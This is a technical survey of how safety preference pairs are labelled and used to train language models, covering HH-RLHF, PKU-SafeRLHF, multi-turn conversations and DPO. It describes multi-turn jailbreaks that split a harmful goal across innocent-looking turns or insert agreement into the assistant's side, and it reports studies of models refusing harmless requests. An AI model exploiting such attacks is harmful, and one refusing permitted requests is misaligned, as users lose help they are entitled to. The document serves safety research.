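GPT-4o-mini labelled 6.6% of the chosen HH-RLHF responses unsafe, far below the 43.7% that Chehbouni and colleagues called harmful. The paper notes that "rejected" in HH-RLHF can mean less helpful, which suggests that its sample includes helpfulness comparisons. The standards also differ, since Chehbouni and colleagues counted an explicit answer to a provocation as harmful, while a judge may label an answer to a mild provocation safe.

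Without a shared definition of harm, labels can also contradict each other. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audits HH-RLHF by scoring each training pair in the context of similar pairs. A language model then compared each of the 8,500 flagged pairs with the neighbour that contradicted it most. The model confirmed a contradiction in 41% of cases, which identified 3,873 flawed records. In some of them, workers had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal. Filters that scored each pair in isolation missed more than 99% of the flawed records.

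Chehbouni and colleagues also tested what models learn from the labels. They trained three older models with DPO, choosing models with little previous safety training so that any refusals would come from HH-RLHF. After training on the helpfulness comparisons alone, the models refused at most 1.4% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a test that also contains safe prompts with similar wording. Training on the full dataset raised the refusal rate on the unsafe prompts to 44–63%, but refusals of safe prompts also rose, from about 0.1% to 16–34%.

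Some of these refusals had little to do with safety. The researchers identified refusals by stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the trained models often apologised for not understanding the question. The models probably learned this from the many chosen replies in which a model had simply failed.

Refusal rates also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. GPT-2 Large, one of the three models, refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but 30% of those with the word "young". Chehbouni and colleagues suspected that the model had linked certain groups with harm, because the harmlessness data mention some groups more often than the helpfulness data do. When they removed every prompt with an identity term, the model's refusal rate for safe prompts on XSTest fell from 34% to 23%, but its refusal rate for unsafe prompts also fell, from 61% to 49%.

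Instructions to labellers matter even when both replies are harmless. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic told workers to choose thoughtful harmless replies over evasive ones. Its researchers suspect that this lowered the harmlessness scores of their earlier helpful-and-harmless model and raised those of a model trained only to be helpful.

### Separate judgements in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF

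Each pair in HH-RLHF is judged on helpfulness or harmlessness, but not both. BeaverTails and its successor, PKU-SafeRLHF, provide both judgements for the same pair and a safe/unsafe flag for each response.

Developers can build triplets from the flags alone. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) groups the BeaverTails responses by prompt, keeps the prompts that have both safe and unsafe responses, and pairs every safe response with every unsafe one. A prompt with three safe and four unsafe responses yields twelve triplets, so a few prompts with many responses can dominate the training set unless the developer caps the triplets per prompt.

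PKU-SafeRLHF has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 flagged question–answer pairs and 166,800 preference comparisons. Ji and colleagues labelled it in four steps:

1. An annotator checks each question and answer against 19 harm categories, with GPT-4's suggested labels and analysis on the screen. The pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category. A safe answer to a dangerous question therefore counts as safe.
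2. The annotator gives each unsafe pair a severity level.
3. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, with the flags visible, and judge separately which is more helpful and which is less harmful.
4. GPT-4 inspects 20% of the labels, and any batch with a pass rate below 80% goes back for relabelling. A human quality team then checks 10% of the remaining data and researchers check 5–10%, both against a threshold of 85%.

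The categories range from violence, drugs and cybercrime to copyright, environmental damage and animal abuse. The severity levels depend on who suffers the harm and what it would take to respond:

| Level | Harm | Response needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight harm to individuals, within the law | Simple personal measures |
| Moderate | Serious harm to individuals or limited harm to groups, possibly illegal | Government or professional help |
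| Severe | Widespread, lasting harm to groups | National or international resources |

Severity levels can also be used as a training signal. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), for example, converts them into binary labels for training reward models. However, minor harm is hard to recognise. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier on their labels and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of cases it finds with the share of its findings that are correct. It scored 0.81 for moderate harm, 0.67 for severe harm and 0.49 for minor harm.

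The definitions also reflect where the researchers wrote them. Private discussion of "reactionary topics" counts as minor harm to national security, and organising an unauthorised medium-scale protest counts as moderate harm to public order. A developer in another country might want its model to help with both, but if it adopted the flags unchanged, it would train the model to refuse.

Ji and colleagues report much higher agreement than Anthropic did. Their crowdworkers and researchers agreed 83.8% of the time, compared with Anthropic's 63%. Across all the pairs they compared, agreement ranged from 82.3% between GPT-4 and crowdworkers to 88.2% between the project manager and researchers. But the 83.8% and 63% figures come from different tasks, and Anthropic's workers had no suggested labels. People who see the same suggestion from GPT-4 may agree more often without being more accurate.

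Separate judgements may also produce better models. Ji and colleagues trained three Alpaca models, which are Llama models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and compared each with the same model before this training. With a single overall preference per pair, the trained models won 86–89% of comparisons on harmlessness and 81–84% on helpfulness, while with separate judgements they won 87–94% and 87–88%. But the runs with separate judgements also used a different RL method, which adds a cost model, so the labels may not be the only cause of the gain.

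### Turning two judgements into one label

DPO needs one chosen and one rejected response, so a developer has to combine the judgements. This is easy when the same response is both more helpful and less harmful. In the table below, the judgements conflict because response A is more helpful and response B is less harmful.

| Safety flags | Chosen by helpfulness only | Chosen by harmlessness only | Chosen by safety first |
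|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | A | B | A |
| Only A safe | A | B | B, but the labels contradict each other |
| Only B safe | A | B | B |
| Both unsafe | A | B | B, though neither is acceptable |

The last column follows the rule used as a baseline in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025). This rule labels the more helpful response "chosen" if both are safe, and the less harmful one "chosen" otherwise.

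**Both safe.** Suppose a user asks how to read their own old messages on a new phone. Response A explains how to restore a backup, and response B suggests contacting the manufacturer. An annotator might consider B slightly less risky because A involves a password. Under the harmlessness rule, they would then label B "chosen", which would train the model to be evasive. Under the safety-first rule, they would label A "chosen" because both responses are safe and A is more useful.

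The same row covers over-refusals, which become the rejected response because they are less helpful. A developer can therefore use the safety-first rule to label response pairs for both harmful and harmless requests.

**If only A is safe**, the labels are inconsistent, because an unsafe response can't be less harmful than a safe one. BeaverTails treated such rankings as errors. A program that applies Liang and colleagues' rule without checking for these errors would choose the unsafe response, so these pairs should go back to an annotator.

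**Only B safe.** In the example of the partner's messages, A gives the steps and B declines. The helpfulness rule would train the model to help with the spying. Annotators don't always consider compliance more helpful, though. In one PKU-SafeRLHF example, a user asks how to bribe an official, and annotators judged the response that recommended a lawyer both safer and more helpful than the one that explained how to do it.

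**Both unsafe.** Here safety first gives the same label as harmlessness only, and training favours the milder of two harmful answers.

Liang and colleagues trained three open models on PKU-SafeRLHF with the safety-first rule and DPO. GPT-4o gave these models harmlessness scores of 6.3–6.5. The researchers' own method, which trains separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combines the changes in their parameters, scored 7.4–8.0 and also scored higher on helpfulness for all three models. The experiment did not compare safety first with the two simpler rules, so it gives little evidence about which rule is best for DPO, and the case for safety first depends mainly on the labels it produces.

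### Pairs with two unsafe responses

One PKU-SafeRLHF prompt asks how to break into a government database, and both responses explain how. Annotators gave both the same harm categories and the highest severity level, but marked one as less harmful. If that response were labelled "chosen", DPO would train the model to prefer a severely harmful answer.

The simplest solution is to discard such pairs. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* removes every pair in PKU-SafeRLHF whose responses have the same flag. But this also removes pairs with two safe responses, including those that contrast a useful answer with an over-refusal. A developer who wants to limit over-refusal should discard only the pairs with two unsafe responses.

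If that would remove most of the data, the developer can repair the pairs instead. Adding one safe response turns two unsafe responses into two triplets. The same model should write all three responses where possible, so that authorship doesn't reveal the label.

Pairs with two unsafe responses are more useful for training a reward model or cost model. During RL, such a model may have to score several bad answers, so it should learn to distinguish minor harms from severe ones. The pairs should keep their absolute flags, because comparisons alone don't provide a safety threshold. SafeDPO, a variant of DPO, also uses the flags, and *Suan* adds two of them to each PKU-SafeRLHF pair for this purpose.

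### People, judges and safety classifiers as labellers

Human labelling takes both money and researchers' time. Ji and colleagues employed 28 full-time annotators at about $8–9 an hour, with an eight-member team to review their work. Human inspection had become the main bottleneck in BeaverTails because each inspector needed frequent contact with the researchers, so PKU-SafeRLHF used GPT-4 for the first inspection.

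People also disagree about what is harmful. Some HH-RLHF workers tested the model with questions about farts, while others asked about violent crimes. About 80% of the data came from workers whom Anthropic recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, all of whom lived in the United States. Ji and colleagues measured agreement between roles in their project, such as crowdworker and researcher, but not between people of different ages, religions or political views. High agreement within one trained team therefore doesn't rule out wide disagreement among the people who will use the model.

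A judge can apply a long written policy and explain its decision. In PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 agreed with different groups of human labellers 82–86% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other. But the choice of labeller can change which prompts enter the training set. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compares a judge with a rule-based labeller on the same pool of responses. The judge produced 1,656 preference pairs and the rules produced 1,594, but the pairs came from partly different prompts. Both labellers produced pairs for 621 prompts, the judge alone for another 194, and the rules alone for another 178.

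Safety classifiers are usually much smaller than the models that serve as judges, which makes them cheap to run on a whole dataset. They give absolute labels, so they can filter pairs but can't decide which of two safe responses is more helpful. Their accuracy also varies widely. Ji and colleagues tested five of them against the PKU-SafeRLHF labels:

| Classifier | Unsafe pairs detected | Safe pairs wrongly flagged |
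|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 5% | 0.2% |
| Perspective API | 11% | 5.3% |
| Llama Guard | 59% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87% | 10.7% |
| Ji and colleagues' own | 94% | 7.7% |

Here a "pair" is a question with one answer. The last classifier had an advantage because it trained on labels from the same dataset.

Even Llama Guard 2 would make a poor filter by itself when strict triplets are rare. Suppose 1,000 response pairs include about 160 strict triplets and 820 pairs of unsafe responses, the proportions GPT-4o-mini found in PKU-SafeRLHF. If the classifier's errors on the two responses are independent, it keeps 160 × 0.89 × 0.87 ≈ 124 of the strict triplets. It also keeps 820 × 0.13 × 0.87 ≈ 93 of the unsafe pairs, because it misses the harm in the chosen response but detects it in the rejected one. More than 40% of the pairs it keeps would then have a harmful chosen response.

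Requiring a second labeller to agree that the chosen response is safe would remove many of these errors, as long as the two labellers don't make the same mistakes. A practical approach is to run a classifier on everything, have a judge apply the developer's own policy to what remains, and send their disagreements to people. People should also check a random sample, since the classifier and the judge may be wrong in the same way.

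### When experts prefer a response that is no safer

Even an expert's overall preference isn't a reliable safety label. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied votes from more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. The clinicians compared answers to medical questions from 13 language models without knowing which model wrote which. They also rated the answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, so the researchers could compare each clinician's preferences with that clinician's safety ratings.

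Of the 26,804 votes in the full dataset, 5,168 had all the ratings needed for this comparison. Among the votes with harmlessness ratings, the clinician preferred the answer they had rated as more harmful in 4.0%, and the two answers tied on harmlessness in another 42.0%. These votes, 46.0% in total, carried no positive safety signal.

A tie isn't necessarily a mistake, because a clinician should choose between two harmless answers on other grounds, as the safety-first rule does. The 4.0% is therefore the better estimate of how often preferences contradict safety. Ties are still a problem for anyone who has only the votes, which don't show whether a clinician chose an answer because it was safer or because it was clearer.

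Elhassan and colleagues also found that length, clarity and completeness predicted the votes slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did (pseudo-R², a measure of fit, was 0.59 and 0.55). All the features together reached only 0.73, so the two groups overlap heavily. Complete answers may be safer, or clinicians may rate well-presented answers as safer than they are. The paper also cites studies in which language-model judges showed similar biases, favouring longer answers, answers in a particular position or their own writing.

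These were medical questions, where harm mostly means bad advice, so the percentages may not apply to requests that a model should decline. The remedy is still relevant to safety triplets. When a clinician had rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, Elhassan and colleagues reversed the vote before ranking the models, and the ranking changed. They could do this only because the clinicians had rated each answer as well as choosing between them.

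## Multi-turn conversations

Suppose a user asks how a messaging app can show the same messages on two devices, and the assistant explains. The user then asks whether the app alerts the account holder when somebody adds a second device, and the assistant answers that too. Many people ask these questions to protect their own accounts. In the third turn, the user mentions that their partner's phone is unlocked at night and asks what to do first. The assistant should now decline, although "What should I do first?" is harmless by itself.

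A single-question triplet can't represent a request that is harmful only in light of earlier turns, because its prompt has no history. Attackers exploit this gap by spreading a harmful goal over several turns that each look acceptable. The history also includes the assistant's own replies, and a language model tends to continue text in the way it began, so a model that has given two helpful answers, or one harmful one, is likely to give another of the same kind.

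Models can comply with far more harmful requests in adversarial conversations than when asked directly. In *MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3 70B complied with 0.5% of direct requests and 44.5% of those made through such conversations. Qwen2.5 7B complied with 4.5% and 78.5%.

The content of a conversation seems to affect refusals more than its length does. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models refused unsafe queries more often as conversations grew longer. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often eight models refuse harmful agent tasks after one exchange and over a full run. The refusal rate was higher over the full run for four models and lower for the other four, with an average difference of 0.063.

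### How far single-question triplets reach

*TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models can have the same loss on single-question triplets even if one replies unsafely in every turn of a conversation and the other never does. Small failure rates also add up over a conversation. If a model that has not yet failed has at least a 2% chance of failing in each turn, it has at least an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of failing at least once in ten turns.

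Single-question triplets can still help if a conversation leads to a request like one in the training set. Li and colleagues derive a bound on the expected number of unsafe replies:

risk ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + L

- B is the total probability that the original model would give to unsafe words, added up over the points that the trained model's conversations reach.
- ρ is the share of B at points that match a training example with the same harmful intent.
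- Δ measures how far training reduced the probability of unsafe words in those examples, by a factor of at least e^Δ.
- ε allows for differences between the conversation and the matching example.
- L is any risk that training added at unmatched points.

Suppose training reduces the probability of unsafe words tenfold, differences between the conversations and the examples halve that reduction to fivefold, and L is zero. The bound is then 28% of B if the triplets cover 90% of B, and 60% if they cover 50%. In the second case, further training on the same triplets cannot bring the bound below 50%. The bound does not prove that the model became safer, because B is based on the trained model's conversations, not the original model's.

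Li and colleagues also trained five models only on single-question triplets, giving some tokens more weight than others. Seven multi-turn attacks succeeded against these models 28.98% of the time on average, compared with 52.81% for previous methods.

### Producing the conversation

Workers can hold the conversations with a model, as they did for HH-RLHF. This produces natural user turns but is expensive, and the assistant's replies come from whichever model the workers talked to.

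Extending an existing question takes less work. In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) started from single questions about images and had a model expand each into a conversation of up to ten turns. Some conversations were harmless, some had a disguised risk and some were openly hostile. However, if all the user's turns are written in advance, the user can't react to the assistant's replies. If the assistant declines in turn 2, the scripted user may still thank it for its help in turn 3.

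To fix this, Hu and colleagues had one model rewrite each user turn to fit the conversation so far and another write the assistant's replies under safety guidelines. They kept a conversation only if every reply passed a safety threshold and the replies were helpful on average. This left 12,934 conversations for SFT.

A simulated user can also adapt to the model being trained. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) alternately trained a simulated attacker and the target model for three rounds, so that the attacker could look for failures that remained after each update. A developer who wants more control can fix the order of the user's moves, such as giving a reason, objecting or asking again, and have a model write only the wording. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) built test conversations this way, and annotators, by majority vote, rated 82.1% of the user turns they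 checked as natural.

A model that refuses harmful actions when continuing a fixed history can still comply in a live conversation. Reflection AI tested Beam as a tool-using agent in both settings. Beam complied 0.0% of the time when it continued a prewritten history that stopped just before a harmful action. It complied in 14.5% of runs when a simulated user pursued a harmful goal for up to 15 turns, adapting to Beam's replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 0.9% and 47.0%. The live test was also stricter, since one step towards the goal could count as compliance even if the model refused later.

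### Where the two responses branch

The simplest multi-turn triplet uses the conversation up to a chosen user turn as its prompt. The two responses are alternative replies to that turn. In the example about the messaging app, the triplet belongs at turn 3:

| Part of the triplet | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The first two questions with their answers, then the request about the partner's unlocked phone |
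| Chosen | Declines to help read the partner's messages and offers to talk through the worry behind the request |
| Rejected | Gives the first step |

If the chosen and rejected responses diverged at turn 1, the chosen response would have to refuse an ordinary question about linked devices. By turn 4, the assistant would already have helped.

Yan and colleagues also branched at turns before the harmful answer. They simulated many continuations of each conversation and recorded how often each turn led to a harmful answer. They made a triplet at each turn where this rate exceeded a threshold, and at the end of each successful attack. The model's own reply was the rejected response, and the model's safer rewrite of it was the chosen one. They then trained three models with DPO on these triplets and compared them with models trained with standard DPO.

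| Mean success of three multi-turn attacks | Before training | Standard DPO | With earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.3% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.8% | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.2% | 37.7% | 26.2% |

Standard DPO achieves most of the reduction in attack success rate. The earlier turns add little for the Llama models, and most of Qwen's extra gain comes from one attack, whose success rate fell from 38.5% to 14.5%. Llama 3 8B, which generated the training conversations, ended with the lowest attack success rate, while Qwen, from a different model family, remained the most vulnerable. This fits the earlier evidence that safety pairs work best when the model being trained wrote them.

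Early branches also risk teaching the model to refuse harmless questions, because a turn can often lead to harm even when the user's question and the assistant's answer are both harmless. If the answer about device alerts becomes a rejected response, training makes the model less willing to give it to anyone, including people who want to protect their accounts. Yan and colleagues found that performance in mathematics, knowledge and general conversation held up fairly well, but these tests do not measure refusals of harmless questions.

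### What the labeller reads

The safety of a response such as "Start by opening the settings menu" can depend on whose phone the user is holding, so a judge needs the earlier turns to assess it. Reflection AI's judge also receives these turns during RL.

A single verdict on the whole conversation can hide the difference between a safe reply and an unsafe one. Suppose the assistant gave the first step of a harmful task in turn 3 and the user asks for the next step in turn 4. A judge that looks for harm anywhere in the conversation will mark it unsafe even if the reply in turn 4 is a refusal. Both candidate replies then get the same label, so they can't form a triplet. The judge should therefore read the whole conversation but label only the candidate reply.

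Labelling each turn separately also catches over-refusals. Human annotators rated every user turn in Reflection AI's test conversations on a four-step scale from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Refusing a harmless turn counts as a failure even if another turn in the same conversation is harmful.

### Which tokens the loss covers

Developers can exclude tokens from the loss with a mask, so that the model reads them as context without learning to produce them. They normally mask the user's words. It is harder to decide whether to mask the assistant's earlier replies.

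Including the conversation history in the scores makes no difference for a DPO triplet whose two responses share that history. The history adds the same amount to both scores, and the loss depends only on the difference between them.

Pairs of whole conversations are harder to use with DPO than pairs of single responses. DPO's derivation includes a normalising term that depends on the prompt, and this term cancels only if both responses follow the same prompt. Once two conversations diverge, their later replies follow different histories, so the term no longer cancels. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn methods, describes this problem and variants of DPO that change the loss to deal with it. Pairs that share the same history and differ only in the next reply avoid the problem.

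In SFT, the loss mask determines which replies the model learns to imitate. If the loss covers every assistant reply, every reply must be good, so a filter like Hu and colleagues' has to check each turn. Reflection AI instead rewrote only the last reply in each of Beam's multi-turn safety examples and trained on that reply alone. The examples could therefore include conversations in which the assistant had already given harmful answers. Those answers served only as context, and Beam learned to refuse the next harmful request.

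This matters because an attacker can sometimes insert text into the assistant's side of the conversation, so that the assistant appears to have already agreed. A model trained only on histories in which the assistant behaved safely has seen no examples of stopping partway. Reflection AI's examples contain no rejected reply, but a developer could add one to each to make triplets. In the phone example, the history would include the harmful reply to turn 3. In the chosen reply to turn 4, the assistant would stop helping and explain why, and in the rejected reply it would give the next step.

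Training on only the last reply means the model isn't trained on the earlier replies in the conversation. A developer can include some of them by cutting the conversation at several turns and making a separate example from each part, with a new final reply where the original was harmful.

Beam's published results do not show how well this recovery training works, because Reflection AI averages them over all turns and does not report early and late turns separately. In each harm category, 40 of every 100 test conversations have several turns, averaging three. Overall, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. It handled clearly harmful requests better (94.7%) than harmful requests with an ambiguous or innocent-sounding purpose (83.4%), which are closer to the kind that emerges over a conversation.

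### Credit for earlier turns

Rewarding only the last reply doesn't train the model to choose one earlier reply over another. In turn 2, the assistant could describe the alerts in a way that shows how to avoid them, or explain how owners can check which devices have access. Both replies may be acceptable, but the first makes a harmful request in turn 3 more likely to succeed. Credit assignment means deciding how much an earlier reply contributed to a later result.

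Guo and colleagues argue that training only on the last turn generalises poorly, because harm builds up over a conversation and the histories in training differ from those in use. Their procedure gives credit to earlier turns:

1. The simulated attacker and the target model hold a conversation.
2. At a harmful turn, a second reply to the same history is obtained. In the first round, the model rewrites its harmful reply under a safety instruction, and in later rounds it samples alternatives.
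3. The conversation continues separately from each reply until it ends.
4. A reward model scores both finished conversations for safety and helpfulness.
5. Training adjusts the probabilities of the two replies to match the difference in scores.

The last step uses a squared loss:

loss = [(1/η)(d₁ − d₂) − (R₁ − R₂)]²

Here d is the change in a reply's log-probability since the start of the round, R is the score of the conversation that followed it, and η controls how strongly scores affect the model. Suppose the conversations score 0.8 and 0.2, and η is 1. The loss reaches zero when the first reply's log-probability has risen by 0.6 more than the second's, so that the ratio of their probabilities is about 1.8 times what it was. If both conversations score the same, the loss is zero when the ratio hasn't changed. DPO has no target for the ratio and would still favour the reply labelled "chosen".

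Three rounds of this training made both target models safer:

| Measure of harm (lower is better) | Zephyr 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the final simulated attacker | 74.5 → 23.5 | 50.5 → 24.0 |
| CoSafe, a multi-turn benchmark | 41.2 → 18.8 | 39.4 → 15.4 |
| BeaverTails, single questions | 24.5 → 11.5 | 21.5 → 10.4 |

The success rates of two attacks not used in Zephyr's training also fell, from 43.5% to 12.5% and from 57.5% to 19.5%. The final simulated attacker still succeeded about half the time against Zephyr models trained with two rival adversarial methods, but those methods differ from MTSA in more than credit assignment. Guo and colleagues also report that MTSA improved safety and helpfulness more than SFT or DPO did.

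The effect on over-refusal is unclear. Zephyr's score on XSTest, where lower means fewer false refusals, fell from 0.283 to 0.231, but the paper's text reports a 5.62% increase in over-refusal. The method also needs extra computation to finish the conversations. Compared with training on the last turn alone, it used 34% fewer training tokens but 20% more tokens in total, counting generated ones.

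A single continuation is a noisy measure of a reply's consequences. Suppose reply A leads to harm in 30% of continuations and reply B in 10%. If each conversation counts as either safe or harmful, comparing one continuation from each reply will correctly favour B 27% of the time, wrongly favour A 7% of the time and show no difference in the other 66%. More continuations would give a clearer signal but take more work to generate and judge.

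The simulated user also affects the result. If it always turns hostile, the conversation will often end badly even after a good answer to an innocent early question, and training may discourage that answer. Guo and colleagues counter this by scoring helpfulness and including harmless prompts. A developer could also sometimes continue from the same early turn with an honest simulated user.

Hu and colleagues score every reply and combine the scores for RL:

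reward = λ × lowest score + (1 − λ) × average score

Suppose one conversation has scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, while another scores 0.7 in all four turns. Both average 0.7, but with λ at 0.5 the first gets a reward of 0.4 and the second gets 0.7, so a harmful reply lowers the reward even when the averages are equal. However, the method uses one reward for the whole conversation to update every assistant reply. The three good replies in the first conversation are penalized along with the bad one, unlike in MTSA, which compares two replies at one turn.

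After SFT and this RL stage, the safety score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, rose from 24.7 to 64.9 on multi-turn tests and from 56.2 to 87.9 on single questions. The multi-turn score improved more but was still much lower. Helpfulness also rose on both. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026), which also trains vision-language models with turn-aware RL, reports better results when the models first learn refusal templates.

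### Models that stay suspicious

A model that has learned to detect harmful intent over several turns may keep refusing after the conversation has become harmless. For example, the user with the unlocked phone might accept the refusal and ask how to talk to their partner about trust. If every training conversation with a sensitive turn ends in a refusal, the model can learn to refuse everything that follows such a turn.

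Zheng and colleagues tested whether models become helpful once a well-meaning user explains an alarming request. They wrote follow-ups for 398 requests that sound harmful but have a harmless purpose, and ran 5,970 conversations with 14 models. For each request, they listed the harmless pieces of information the user needed, about 18 on average, and counted how many the model provided.

| Condition | Information provided, range over 14 models |
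|---|---|
| First reply to the unexplained request | 10.5–37.6% |
| Request and purpose stated together | 25.1–72.1% |
| Conversation without an explanation | 15.3–49.6% |
| Conversation in which the user explains | 37.0–75.2% |

Thirteen of the 14 models recovered, providing more information when the user explained the purpose later in the conversation than when the user stated it at the start. This comparison favours conversations with several replies, because an item counts if it appears in any of them. Conversations without an explanation had the same advantage but gained only 5–20 percentage points over the first reply, compared with 24–51 points for those with one. Explanations therefore helped much more than extra turns or objections to the refusal.

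Some models became less safe as they became more helpful. On a five-point scale where 4 or more means harmful, the average score of Qwen3-Next-80B's worst replies rose from 1.5 to 3.9, while that of Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 1.5 to 2.1. Conversations ended at similar levels of harm however cautiously the model began. Multi-turn data should therefore teach a model which details to give after a user explains their purpose, since a stated purpose doesn't make every detail safe to give.

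Models can also become more cautious without an explicit harmful request. In *Persistent Personas?*, models that played an assigned character refused more harmless queries as conversations about that character went on. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) includes a multi-turn benchmark for exaggerated refusals, partly to detect models that fail to account for context.

The remedy is to add triplets in which the history looks suspicious but the last request is harmless:

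| History | Last request | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asked to read a partner's messages and the assistant declined | How to raise the suspicion with the partner | Helps plan the conversation | Refuses because of the earlier request |
| The user asked to read a partner's messages and the assistant declined | How to set a passcode on their own phone | Explains how | Refuses because of the earlier request |
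| The user asked about linked devices and alerts | How to remove an unknown device from their own account | Gives the steps | Refuses on privacy grounds |

The third row has the same opening as the harmful conversation, so the model can't use the first two questions to predict a refusal. Training also needs long conversations that are harmless throughout. Every multi-turn task in Beam's safety RL data contains a harmful turn, so the model could learn to treat length as a warning sign unless the rest of the training data includes enough of these.

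### Actions as rejected responses

For an agent that uses tools, the unsafe response can be an action, such as opening the account of the user's partner, even if the final message is a polite apology. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) therefore have a judge compare complete records of an agent's plans, tool calls and messages. The agent attempts each task four times, the judge compares every pair of attempts, and the results become rewards for RL. The loss excludes the tools' output because the agent didn't write it. The agent can also choose refusal as an action, which includes a reason and ends the task. Training halved the harm score of Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.18 to 0.09. Phi-4 was already cautious, and training mainly reduced its needless refusals but made it somewhat less safe. Sometimes the best chosen response completes part of the task instead of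 stopping. The judge instructions in *LCO* (2026) allow an agent to skip the unsafe part, tell the user and finish the rest. If a user asks an agent to back up their own messages and their partner's, the chosen trajectory can back up the user's messages and decline the rest, while the rejected one opens both accounts.

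## Training directly on the pairs: DPO and its safety variants

For a single triplet, the DPO loss is

loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − ln(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] )

- x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. π_ref(y|x) is the same quantity for the frozen reference model.
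- ln(π/π_ref) is the change in a response's log-probability since training began. A change of +2 makes the response e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely.
- β sets how much a given change counts.
- σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model.

The product of β and the bracket is called the margin.

The formula comes from the usual objective of RL, which is to maximise a response's score r while staying close to the reference model. The penalty for drifting is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This problem has an exact solution:

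π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the score gives r = β ln(π*/π_ref) + β ln Z(x). The Z terms cancel in the Bradley–Terry formula, which leaves the DPO loss.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the triplet is the one about the partner's phone:

| Change in log-probability: refusal | Change in log-probability: steps | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
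| 0 (before training) | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| +2 | −10 | 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 | 0.26 |
| −3 | −15 | 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 | 0.26 |

The last two rows have the same loss, but in the last one the refusal has become 20 times less likely. DPO controls only the gap between the two responses. When both lose probability, other responses gain it, and the triplet doesn't determine which ones. They could be other refusals or other ways of giving the steps.

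### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it by training OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a single prompt to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

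They trace the effect to the vectors a model uses to represent words. With one-word answers, DPO favours words that lie in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose one axis runs from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is −1 − (−2) = +1, which points towards agreement. "Yes" therefore becomes more likely relative to both other words, even though it isn't in the training triplet.

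Two refusals of the same request are similar in meaning, like "No" and "Never", and DPO on such pairs can make a model refuse less often. Razin and colleagues took two models that already had some safety training and sampled two responses from each model for every unsafe prompt in a refusal benchmark. A judge labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over other responses, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label. Both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B IT. The rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

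Razin and colleagues then built a score to find the responsible pairs. It adds up the model's hidden states (its internal vectors) over the tokens of each response, giving H⁺ for the chosen response and H⁻ for the rejected one:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − |H⁺|²

Pairs with similar responses score high. In tests on general preference data, the score correctly ranked groups of pairs by how much displacement they caused, while the number of edits between the two responses did not. For the safety data, the researchers adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on this subset raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the fall, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

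Most of the high-scoring pairs contained two refusals or two compliant answers, and training on either kind alone lowered refusal rates. A developer with a safety flag on every response can therefore find the pairs that probably cause the drop without computing hidden states. The result also shows that self-generated pairs, which worked best for Wang and colleagues, can seriously damage a model's safety when the responses in most pairs don't differ in safety.

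### Safety in the first few tokens

The DPO loss also doesn't depend on where in a response the probability changes. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a fall of 10 can come entirely from the first token. The model then rarely starts the harmful answer, but once it has started, it is as likely to continue as before.

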